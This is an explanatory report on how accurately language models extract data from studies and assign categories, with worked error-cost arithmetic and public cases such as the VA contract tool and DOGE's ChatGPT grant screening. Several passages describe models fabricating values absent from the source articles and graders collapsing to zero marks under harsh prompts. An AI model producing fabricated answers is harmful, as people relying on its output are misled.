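In a 2024 proof of concept, Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to extract 16 items from each of ten published trials. They compared its answers with human extraction. Claude 2 got 154 of the 160 items right (96.3%), and four of the six errors were omissions.

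A companion study, *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, also tested OpenAI's GPT-4. Working from PDFs, GPT-4 got only 68.8% of items right, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026). When the researchers supplied selected text from the same PDFs, GPT-4 got every item right and Claude 2 got 98.7%. Most of GPT-4's errors therefore arose before it had the relevant passage in readable form. The test doesn't show whether bad PDF conversion or bad searching caused them, because selecting the text also removed the need to search for it.

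*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), the later and more informative study, compared two ways of extracting data from the same 63 studies, within six systematic reviews that were already under way. One team extracted the data in the usual way. In the other, a version of Claude made the first extraction and a person checked it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each answer judged the results. Of 9,341 data items, the assisted method got 91.0% right and the human-only method 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with the assisted method and 2.7% with the human-only method. The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

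This is good evidence that a person working with a 2024 model can match people working without one. It does not give an error rate for the model alone, because a person had corrected its output.

Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) tested a model alone in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*. They asked ChatGPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 papers on exercise and falls, and asked each question twice from separate accounts, which gave 484 answers. Two human reviewers had extracted the data independently and then agreed on the reference answers. Of the model's answers, 92.4% were correct, 5.2% were false, and 2.5% were incomplete or missing.

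Jensen and colleagues compare this "mere 5.2% error" with the human error rates of 17.7% and 14.5% from the 2006 trial. The comparison is unfair to the humans. The 2006 rates include omissions, but the 5.2% does not, and the model's rate rises to 7.6% when omissions are counted. The two studies also used different documents and questions. The grading of the model was generous, because an answer could include irrelevant or even false material as long as it answered the question correctly. The two graders had also typed in the questions, so they knew they were grading a model.

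### Why other studies report much lower scores

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and got far worse results. In February 2026, they asked four models for 22 fields from each of 91 articles about the use of AI on brain scans. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exactly matched the reference on 56.4% of answers, Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 51.3% and GPT-5.2 on 46.5%. All four had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their three models with newer ones.

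It would be a mistake to conclude that models got worse between 2024 and 2026. The scores depend mostly on the kind of field:

| Kind of field | Examples | Exact matches, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Publication year, study design | 88.9% to 92.9% |
| Short text with a little interpretation | Country, journal, type of scan | 47.0% to 63.3% |
| Information from several sections, or expert judgement | Sample size, type of validation, main performance result | 2.7% to 15.5% |

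Exact matching accounts for some of the low scores. All four models scored 0% on the main performance result. The reference might give a decimal where the model gave a percentage, or one value where the model listed several. When Sulaimanov and colleagues compared the meaning instead, the models had the right result in 89% to 98% of articles. Correcting this field alone would add about four percentage points to each model's overall score. The models also matched the journal's name only about a third of the time. The name is printed on the article, so the mismatches are most likely differences in form, such as abbreviations.

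Other low scores are on fields that require judgement. An article may give the number of patients, the number of scans and the size of the test set, and a reviewer has to decide which of them is the sample size. Gemini matched the reference on 57% of sample sizes and GPT-5.2 on 4%. Some fields have no stated value to copy. For example, a reader has to piece together the study's procedure to rate the risk that test data leaked into a model's training. This is closer to categorisation than to extraction, and two experts could reasonably disagree.

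Numerical outcomes are hard even when the trial states them. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, used 36 studies from a Japanese guideline on sepsis and three models from 2024:

| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |
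| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |

The grading exaggerates the difference between the two columns. A description, such as that of the participants, counted as error-free if about 80% of its content was right, whereas all the numbers in an outcome had to be right. Still, the outcomes go into the pooled estimate, so an average over both kinds of item would make a system look better than it is at extracting the values that matter most.

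The prompt also makes a large difference to how many results a model finds. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on 58 trials. With a general prompt, the models found between 21% and 45% of the statistical results in the reference answers. When the prompt named the outcomes that the meta-analysis needed, they found between 38% and 76%. Many of the original omissions were therefore values that the general prompt had not clearly requested. The second test is a fairer comparison with human reviewers, because they start with a list of the outcomes to collect.

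An article's language can matter as much as any of these factors. Gong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 found 75% of the data in English articles but only 36% in articles in other languages.

### Major and minor errors in a public health pipeline

Most of these studies count errors but report little about their severity. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) graded the severity of theirs in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*. They work mainly at the UK Health Security Agency, which built the extraction system around Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The system splits an article into chunks, searches for those most relevant to each question and passes only these to the model. If the search misses the right passage, the model can't find the answer.

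The test covered 173 fields from 24 studies of measures against COVID-19, such as testing in schools. Two people graded each answer against data from an earlier published review:

| Grade | Meaning | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The answer is correct | 72 (42%) |
| Minor error | A small misstatement or gap that doesn't affect the review's results | 48 (28%) |
| Major error | A misrepresentation that seriously damages the review | 37 (21%) |
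| Missing | The model returned no data | 8 (4.6%) |
| Not stated in article | The article doesn't state the information | 6 (3.5%) |
| Fabricated | The answer comes from nowhere in the article | 2 (1.2%) |

Answering "a city in Scotland" for a study that took place in Glasgow was a minor error, while reporting an outcome that the study never evaluated was a major one. The graders also judged that 68% of the answers would have been acceptable from a human reviewer. Not counting acceptable answers as errors lowers the average error rate from 58% to 32%. That is still too high to use the answers without checking, and the 21% rate of major errors is more worrying.

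Scores varied widely by data field. For the study's objective, 79% of answers were accurate and 92% acceptable. For its outcomes, only one answer in 24 was fully accurate and half were acceptable. Some of the failures probably come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt for the study period used the phrase "the duration of the study", with "10 weeks" as an example, but the reference answers were dates. The prompt for outcomes was about what had been monitored in the study, but the human reviewers had recorded only the outcomes relevant to their review.

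Simmons and colleagues also ran the extraction ten times for 116 of the fields, with the model set to vary its output as little as possible. On average, the most common answer appeared in 7.1 of the ten runs. Any change in wording counted as a different answer, so the extracted facts varied less than this figure suggests. Oami and colleagues repeated their extractions at intervals of two to six weeks and found that 45% to 66% of outcome answers were consistent across sessions. A single test run can therefore be misleading about an individual field, even if the overall average is stable.

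### Omissions, wrong values and fabrications

Several studies found that models leave out data more often than they invent it. Li and colleagues classified about 22,000 errors, and 88% were omissions. Another 10% were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 patients instead of 17. In Oami and colleagues' study, 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data were omissions, depending on the model, and 4% to 10% were fabrications. With its original prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro left out 136 of 208 outcome values in the first session. Asking it to review its answer afterwards raised its average share of error-free outcomes from 28% to 63%.

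In Sulaimanov and colleagues' test, by contrast, between 90% and 97% of errors were wrong values. Claude Opus 4.5 left out only 26 of 2,002 items, compared with 101 for GPT-5.2, but gave nearly as many wrong answers. The difference between the studies makes sense because a system that has to find dozens of numbers scattered through a trial report can easily miss some, while one that has to choose among "retrospective", "prospective" and "mixed" will nearly always choose something. Sulaimanov and colleagues did not check how many of the wrong values were fabrications.

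The best-supported claim is that outright fabrication is a small share of the errors researchers have classified. Fabrication is more likely when the paper doesn't contain the requested information. Jensen and colleagues found more false answers in these cases, and the model's two sessions agreed only 77% of the time, compared with 98% when the information was there. Asking the model first whether the study had collected the data did not fully solve the problem. Gong and colleagues report that pairing two models reduced fabrication from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

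Human reviewers also enter values that the document doesn't contain. In 221 of the 1,762 faulty entries that Xu and colleagues found, the trial had not reported on a side effect and the reviewers had entered zero cases. These were about 2% of all the entries checked. A false zero is easy to overlook, and it makes a treatment look safer than the evidence shows.

### What a comparison with human answers can show

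If the reference answers are what human reviewers wrote down, the humans score 100% by definition and a model can at best tie with them. Such a test measures how often the model agrees with the reviewers, so it can't show that the model is more accurate than they are, even when it is.

Even if the model's errors and the reference's are not independent, the reference's error rate and the rate of disagreement still limit what the model's true error rate can be. As before, let *e* be the model's true error rate and *r* the reference's, and let *d* be the share of fields on which the two differ. If every field has exactly one correct value, *e* must lie between |*d* − *r*| and *d* + *r*. Jensen and colleagues' model differed from the reference on 7.6% of answers. If their reference answers had the 14.5% error rate of double extraction in the 2006 trial, the model's true error rate could be from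 6.9% to 22.1%. With a reference error rate of 3%, the range would be 4.6% to 10.6%.

Gartlehner and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having adjudicators judge both methods. The two sets of answers agreed on only 77.2% of items, so the assisted method would have appeared to have an error rate of 23% if the human-only answers had been the reference. The adjudicated error rates were 9% for the assisted method and 11% for the human-only method. These add up to less than 23%, so in some cases the answers must have differed and both been acceptable.

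In medical research, extractors often choose different data from the same trial, because a trial may report the same outcome at several time points or for several groups of patients. Carroll and colleagues (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews that had covered the same eight trials, treating their own as the reference. In the other two reviews, the extractors had chosen different data for 8% to 42% of entries, depending on the outcome, and 8% to 17% of entries were inaccurate. In a 2009 study by Tendal and colleagues, pairs of experienced methodologists got matching results (within a tenth of a standard deviation) for only 61% of trials, and pairs of PhD students for 46%.

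A model that disagrees with a human reviewer on a third of trial results may therefore do no worse than a second expert. To find out, an evaluator needs to know how often two people disagree on the same documents, and most of the model studies don't report this.

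## Error rates in categorisation, and why rare categories suffer most

Researchers who test categorisation often measure how closely two people agree on the same records, which most of the medical extraction studies did not do. On many tasks people agree less than one might expect, and some models come close to the human level. But most published figures are averages over all categories, and a model can have a good average while missing most of the records in a rare category.

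### How models compare with people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same written instructions to 100 texts per study. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

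Other researchers have tested longer lists of categories. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to sort 36,062 job descriptions into the 390 detailed occupations on an international list. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from more than 70,000 codes. *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports a test of the UK government's Consult tool, which assigns themes to the public's written responses to consultations. The test involved 125 reviewers and a consultation about disability benefits.

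Exam marking closely resembles categorisation, since the grader picks a mark from a fixed scale. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark the computer vision exams of 570 students. Two people had already marked each exam.

| Task | Measure | Model against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts, seven concepts that people coded more consistently | Alpha | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.61 |
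| Political texts, seven concepts that people coded less consistently | Alpha | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job descriptions | Same detailed code | 42.6% | 51% to 56% |
| Consultation responses | F1 | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| Exam marks out of 35 | Average difference in marks | 1.64 (best model, Gemini 3 Flash) | 2.61 |
| Hospital diagnoses | F1 | 35% to 58% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Not reported |

The ranges for political texts leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. None of the tests covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

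The Consult result is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed the ones they disagreed with instead of labelling the responses from scratch. Almost any reasonable draft would do well under that design, since two reviewers who make different changes to a draft end up further from each other than either is from the draft. Reviewers left 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers worked independently and never made the same change, they would match on 53% of responses (0.73²). In an earlier phase of the test, pairs of reviewers matched on 65%.

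The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports results for a second government tool. Its F1 was 75% when people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 93% when they amended its answers. The two tests used different questions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap, but 75% is the safer figure.

The London Weekly's *AI breakthrough helps government work smarter and save millions* reports another flattering comparison. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two human teams 83% of the time, while the teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either team is much easier than matching a particular one, and a tool that copied the answer of a randomly chosen team would score 100%.

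The table also understates how far the model trails human coders on job descriptions. Two centres coded each description, and a third expert settled the differences to produce the reference answers. If that expert always chose one of the two codes, the centres would match the reference on about 75% to 78% of descriptions on average, compared with 42.6% for the model. However, the coders read the original Chinese and the model read an English translation, which may have lowered its score.

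The exam result is better supported. Comparing a model with the average of two graders is lenient, because averaging cancels some of each grader's quirks. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared how far the model was from each grader with how far the graders were from each other. Of the six model set-ups that had matched or beaten the human figure on the first test, three were better than a human grader on this stricter test and three were about level.

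People's consistency varies a great deal between studies of the same task, so a model that is worse than one office's coders may be better than another's. In *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding*, a survey experiment in England, office coders agreed with each other on 95.1% of detailed occupation codes. In Zambia, Rossow (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did better than the survey's own enumerators on most digits of the occupation and industry codes.

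### The confusion matrix and a rare category

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how many records from each true category the model put in each category. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 1,000,000 records belong to a critical category, such as reports of a dangerous product fault. A classifier has 99% sensitivity (also called recall), meaning that it flags 99% of the critical records, and 99% specificity, meaning that it leaves 99% of the other records unflagged.

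| | Flagged as critical | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical records | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Other records | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The classifier raises 10,980 flags and 990 of them are correct, so its precision is 9%. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because 1% of the 999,000 items outside the category is far more than 99% of the 1,000 items in it. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 99.9%.

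A classifier that never uses the critical category misses all 1,000 critical records, yet it classifies 99.9% of records correctly, compared with 99.0% for the first classifier.

This happens because overall accuracy is the average of each category's recall, weighted by that category's share of the records. The critical category here has a weight of 0.1%, so if its recall fell from 99% to zero, overall accuracy would drop by only about 0.1 percentage points.

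In macro-averaging, the evaluator scores each category separately and takes the unweighted average, so a category with 1,000 records counts as much as one with 999,000.

| Measure | First classifier | Classifier that never uses the category |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Recall for critical records | 99% | 0% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 99% | 50% |
| Precision of critical flags | 9% | No flags |
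| Macro-averaged F1 | 58% | 50% |

Macro-averaged recall ranks the two correctly, but it does not show that 91% of the first classifier's flags are wrong, so an evaluator also needs the precision for the critical category. Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on how the firm uses the flags. If people check every flag, the classifier has cut their reading from a million records to about 11,000. If the firm acts on the flags automatically, it will usually act on the wrong record. If it only counts the flags, it will estimate the category at eleven times its true size, unless it corrects the total for the known error rates.

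The same arithmetic inflates agreement between people. In one of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, their three coders agreed on 90% of labels for whether a text dealt with commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37, which implies that about 9% of the labels were "yes". Coders who assigned "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 84% of the time, so 90% is only a modest improvement. The Department for Transport's tool had raw agreement above 92% in both tests, even though F1 was 18 points lower in one than in the other. Most themes are absent from most responses, and those absences count as agreement, just as correct blanks count towards field accuracy.

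### What separate scores for each category reveal

The job codes in Langezaal and colleagues' study are used in research on occupational disease. A reference table links each occupation to hazards such as solvents and dust, and the researchers checked whether looking up the model's code gave the right exposure. The table below gives some of their results, along with the accuracy of a program that labelled every job unexposed.

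| Hazard | Jobs exposed | Accuracy, all jobs | Accuracy if every job is called unexposed | Exposed jobs correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapours, gases, dust and fumes | 61% | 92.8% | 39% | 94.3% |
| Aromatic solvents | 24% | 89.9% | 76% | 72.7% |
| Metals | 12% | 95.2% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Herbicides | 12% | 98.6% | 88% | 97.7% |
| Chlorinated solvents | 11% | 93.9% | 89% | 76.2% |

For chlorinated solvents, the model was 93.9% accurate but missed about 960 of the 4,046 exposed jobs. Langezaal and colleagues note that missing an exposed worker is often the error that does the most damage to the study that follows. Exposure to herbicides is about as rare, but the model found nearly all of the exposed jobs, so rarity alone does not make a category hard. Farm jobs are probably easier to recognise from a short description than jobs that involve solvents.

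Exposure was right far more often than the occupation itself because many confusions are harmless for this purpose. A list of the commonest ones makes that visible:

| Reference occupation | Correct | Commonest wrong answer | Share given that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 2.3% | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 55.5% |
| Market gardeners and crop growers | 3.9% | Field crop and vegetable growers | 47.3% |
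| Stenographers and typists | 4.8% | Office clerks | 42.8% |
| Technical and commercial sales representatives | 44.6% | Shop salespersons and demonstrators | 23.7% |

Confusing bookkeepers with bookkeeping clerks hardly matters in a study of solvent exposure, since both work in offices. It would matter a lot in a study of pay or skill levels, because the two codes differ mainly in the skill required. The same confusion matrix can therefore be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another, so an evaluator has to check how each of the common confusions would affect the intended use.

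In hospital coding, Yock and colleagues deliberately included enough rare codes to score them separately. They counted a code as rare if it appeared at most 100 times in the training data of PLM-ICD, an older kind of classifier trained on hospital records, and as common if it appeared more than 1,000 times. The other two systems compared use Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model searches the official coding manuals freely, and in the other, CodeSeeker, it follows a fixed series of steps.

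| System | Rare codes, F1 | Uncommon codes, F1 | Common codes, F1 | Injury and external-cause codes, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 22.7% | 47.1% | 65.6% | 25.6% to 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free search | 35.4% | 42.5% | 57.7% | 27.6% to 36.3% |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 48.3% | 60.7% | 1.0% to 2.7% |

PLM-ICD learned from labelled examples, and it had few of them for rare codes. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which introduced the design behind CodeSeeker, cites earlier work in which a code's F1 rose with the number of training examples up to about 100 and then levelled off. A language model can instead read the definition of an unfamiliar code in the manual. Access to the manuals nearly doubled Claude's F1 on rare codes, from 18.2% to 35.4%, and raised it much less on common ones.

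Part of the drop on rare codes is arithmetic, because precision falls as a category gets rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as the invented example showed. Yock and colleagues' sample has a higher proportion of rare codes than a normal run of patients would, so precision on those codes could be lower still in everyday use.

CodeSeeker scored best on rare codes but failed almost completely on codes for injuries and their causes, including common codes. A patient who breaks a hip in a fall needs one code for the fracture and others for the fall and the place where it happened. The coding rules require the place code even when nothing in the summary prompts a search for it, and CodeSeeker's fixed steps did not retrieve it. Even with free search, 66% to 86% of the missed injury and cause codes had never come up in any search.

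Models do much better when they choose from a good shortlist. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) used a search engine to supply candidate codes for primary care, and 28 of 33 models reached an F1 above 80%. Langezaal and colleagues' system included the right occupation in its first 30 candidates 87.8% of the time but in its final five only 69.4% of the time, which limited the accuracy of the last step.

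Models also score better on broad categories than on narrow ones. Langezaal and colleagues' model got the first digit of the occupation code right for 70.7% of jobs, but all four digits right for only 42.6%. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3 70B specially trained on synthetic records achieved an F1 of 86% for the general category of a diagnosis and 70% for the exact code. For a buyer who needs the exact code, the second figure in each pair is the relevant one.

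The Consult evaluation also left out rare themes when it checked whether reviewers' changes altered the ranking of themes. It found that themes moved by half a place on average, but it excluded those that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. This was sensible, since a handful of changes can move a small theme many places, but it means the ranking check provides no evidence about how well Consult handles an unusual objection raised by a few dozen people. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult's usual error was to miss a theme.

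### When a grader gives nearly everyone zero

Habibullah and colleagues found a failure that average error does not capture well. They added three sentences to the instructions, telling the model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "never give partial credit" for tasks that do not run correctly. An instructor could easily write similar instructions.

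With neutral instructions, the 17 open models tested had average errors between 2.9 and 7.5 marks out of 35. With harsh instructions, 14 of the 17 had average errors of 8 marks or more. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average mark of 0.00, and a third model averaged 0.56. Neither a model's size nor its score under neutral instructions predicted which models would fail this way.

Giving every student zero produces an average error of about 26 marks, the average mark that the human graders gave. Smaller average errors are harder to interpret. GLM-4-32B had a lower average error than Gemma 3 27B (9.7 marks compared with 11.6), but it gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question, while Gemma gave nobody zero. Gemma's marks were too low but still showed differences between students, whereas GLM's showed none between the nearly half who got zero.

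Habibullah and colleagues therefore classified behaviour separately from average error. They called it a refusal when a model gave at least 90% of students zero and its marks hardly varied. They called it a collapse when the model still distinguished between students but its average error was at least about three times the gap between human graders. In ordinary categorisation, the equivalent of a refusal is a model that puts almost every record in one category. Counting how often the model uses each label would reveal this, even without reference answers.

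The harsh instructions affected the commercial models less, raising GPT-5.5's average error from 2.4 to 4.4 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same instructions made ten of the open models worse and seven better, because those seven had been marking too generously and the harshness offset this. A test on one exam with one set of instructions would have missed these effects. After further training on about 3,900 human-marked answers, five small models' average error changed by at most 0.32 marks under harsh instructions.

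### When people disagree about the right label

As with trial data, a model and a person can label a text differently without either being wrong. Nakamura and colleagues looked for such cases by setting aside one of their three coders at a time, and found that models and people mostly had trouble with the same texts. For the concepts that people coded more consistently, the models matched the coder who was set aside on 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they did not.

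Vague instructions were part of the cause. For one concept, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the three human coders and the models coded the texts again. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between them and several of the newer models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The human coders had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so other people would probably improve less.

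For some labels, an error rate means very little because human coders don't agree on the right answer. When three coders judged whether a text used emotive rhetoric, pairs of them agreed 53% of the time, slightly less than chance would predict. A model would score very badly against any one of these coders, as would the other two.

Nakamura and colleagues go a bit far in concluding that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models on quality alone. Their coders had no training or practice round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, which would give the models a higher standard to meet. Two coders can also agree with a third equally often even when one of them consistently makes an avoidable mistake. Even on the texts where two people agreed, the models differed from the third person on 11% to 19%, and some of those differences must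 be plain errors by either the model or the person.

When models agree, a mistake they share can go unnoticed, as with micro1's reference answers. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models from different companies gave identical codes to 58.9% of students' survey answers, and the researchers accepted those codes without further review. They stress that this agreement shows the coding is reliable, not that it is valid by human judgement.

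Sometimes the person who wrote the text can supply the missing information. In the English survey experiment, everyone stayed in the same job between two rounds of questions, yet the office coders' codes matched across rounds only 73.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% agreement between coders. People had presumably described the same job differently. *SOCbot* describes a system in which a language model asks the respondent about tasks, industry or qualifications during the interview if a job title is too vague to code with confidence. The system's reliability was comparable to that of trained human coders.

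## How the cost of an error changes the picture

Separate scores for each category show where a model makes its errors, but not what those errors cost. The usual way to combine frequency and cost is expected loss. An evaluator lists the types of error, estimates how likely each one is on a single record, multiplies each probability by the cost of that error and adds up the products. Multiplying the sum by the number of records gives the expected loss:

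expected loss = N × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …) = N × Σ pᵢcᵢ

Here N is the number of records, pᵢ is the probability that a record contains an error of type i, and cᵢ is the cost of that error. If each record has at most one error, the expected total cost is N times the average error rate times the average cost of an error. The average error rate is therefore a safe way to rank two systems only if their errors cost about the same on average.

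### Two systems for the same invoices

Suppose a firm can choose between two systems to process 100,000 invoices. System A makes 1,000 errors, and each costs $20 in staff time. System B makes 200 errors, of which 199 also cost $20 each, but the other is a misread amount that leads the firm to pay $1,000,000 it doesn't owe and can't recover.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 200 |
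| Average error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Cost of the $20 errors | $20,000 | $3,980 |
| Cost of the wrong payment | None | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $1,003,980 |
| Average cost per error | $20 | $5,020 |

B makes errors a fifth as often as A, but they cost about fifty times as much in total. B would still be the better choice if its errors cost up to $100 each on average. The single wrong payment raises that average to $5,020.

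The firm might not discover this from experience. If B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the wrong payment on each invoice, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of processing all 100,000 invoices without making that error. In that case, B costs the firm about $4,000 and looks better than A on both cost and accuracy. A short record of past losses is therefore a poor guide to how often such an error occurs, and the firm needs another way to estimate it.

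Expected loss also doesn't reflect how losses are spread. A loss of $10 on each of 100,000 invoices counts the same as a single loss of $1,000,000. A large company might be indifferent between the two, but a small firm that the single loss would bankrupt should not be.

Only errors that nobody corrects count towards the loss in the formula. If a manager had to approve every payment above $10,000 and reliably noticed the wrong ones, B would again be the cheaper system. The cost of an error therefore depends on what people do with the output, which is the hardest thing to establish in the cases that have become public.

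### 1,100 contracts at $34 million each

In March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to extract data from its contracts and identify those it could cancel. A source gave reporters the code and some of its results, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). The news organisation ProPublica (2025) then showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement, who all said the code was flawed.

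The developer, Sahil Lavingia, was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran at the time. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000. Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

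The tool processed each contract in two steps, which ProPublica describes in a separate analysis of the prompts. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and the "total contract value". It then labeled the contract as "munchable" or not. Lavingia used that word for contracts the VA could do without. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or a few pages. The experts pointed out that OpenAI's models can process more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

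The model extracted a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the extracted value was nearly a thousand times too high. Together, the extracted values added up to about $37 billion in spending.

ProPublica identifies two causes of wrong values. In some cases, the tool reported a misleadingly large amount because it had an outdated version of the contract. In others, the model picked up an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica calls the wrong amounts hallucinations, but a number copied from elsewhere in the document is wrong but not fabricated. Neither cause fully explains why the same figure appeared about 1,100 times. The repetition suggests a systematic error, which counting repeated values would have revealed. The extraction was also unnecessary, because public databases such as USASpending already held the correct amounts.

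The second step produced more than 2,000 flags. In the prompt, Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he didn't explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the contract described as "critical safety devices". The model had recorded every field for that contract as "not found" and still judged it munchable.

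Lavingia's revisions to the prompt probably led the model to wrongly flag more contracts. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past mistakes addressed cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts, and correcting only one kind of error usually increases the other.

How much harm the tool did is unclear. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another for analysing blood samples in a research project. A few days later, ProPublica reported that VA officials put total cancellations at nearly 600, while Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655. Neither total shows how many cancellations began with a flag from the tool, or how many the VA would have made anyway.

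The VA says that its staff, including the experts responsible for each contract, reviewed the list at several levels, and that the cancellations will not harm veterans. Lavingia also says no contract was terminated "without human review". The quality of that review is hard to judge. VA employees told ProPublica that in earlier rounds of DOGE cuts they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours. An internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters. These accounts predate Lavingia's tool, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff handled its list.

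Lavingia accepted that the code had made mistakes and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also said that VA staff later corrected the wrong contract values. If so, the most striking errors may have done little harm beyond taking up the time needed to fix them. A wrong flag is harder to correct than a wrong amount, because a reviewer can't look up whether a hospital needs a contract.

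### Recruits and grants in the wrong category

How much harm a categorisation error does often depends on its direction. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) describes an AI tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to sort recruits by their résumés. Those with police experience took a four-week online course. The others were supposed to attend an eight-week academy course, which included firearms training and immigration law. According to two unnamed officials, the tool treated anyone with the word "officer" on their résumé as experienced, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

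Sending an experienced officer to the academy wastes a few weeks, but sending a novice on the short course could put an armed, poorly trained person on the street. If the second mistake is 20 times as bad as the first, ICE should choose the short course only when the chance that the recruit is experienced exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. The word "officer" alone is weak evidence that a recruit is experienced.

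The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed the error but called it a "technological snag". It said that about 200 hires were affected, that they then went to the academy, and that nobody took up enforcement duties without appropriate training. ICE was aiming to hire 10,000 officers, so 200 would be 2% of the target, which would look respectable as an average error rate. However, ICE had probably hired only some of the 10,000 when it found the mistake.

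NBC News does not say whether the tool was a language model, and matching a single word is typical of much simpler software. The case is therefore better evidence of the cost of a wrong category than of how often language models choose one. Hiring pressure also threatened recruits' training. In December 2026, the department's inspector general concluded that the department had abandoned training protections to meet its hiring targets, as Hanson (2026) reports in *Trump’s Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers ‘Weakened Readiness’*.

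In the third case, which does involve a language model, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, in April 2025. Federal judge Colleen McMahon describes how they chose the grants in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that the staff had rated "not applicable" and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", requesting a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

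ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts, a project to digitise medical books with movable flaps, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. For the history, its explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI" without naming any connection. Fox had given ChatGPT the grants that staff had already judged unrelated, the group in which a yes was least likely to be correct. The words "at all" made false alarms even more likely.

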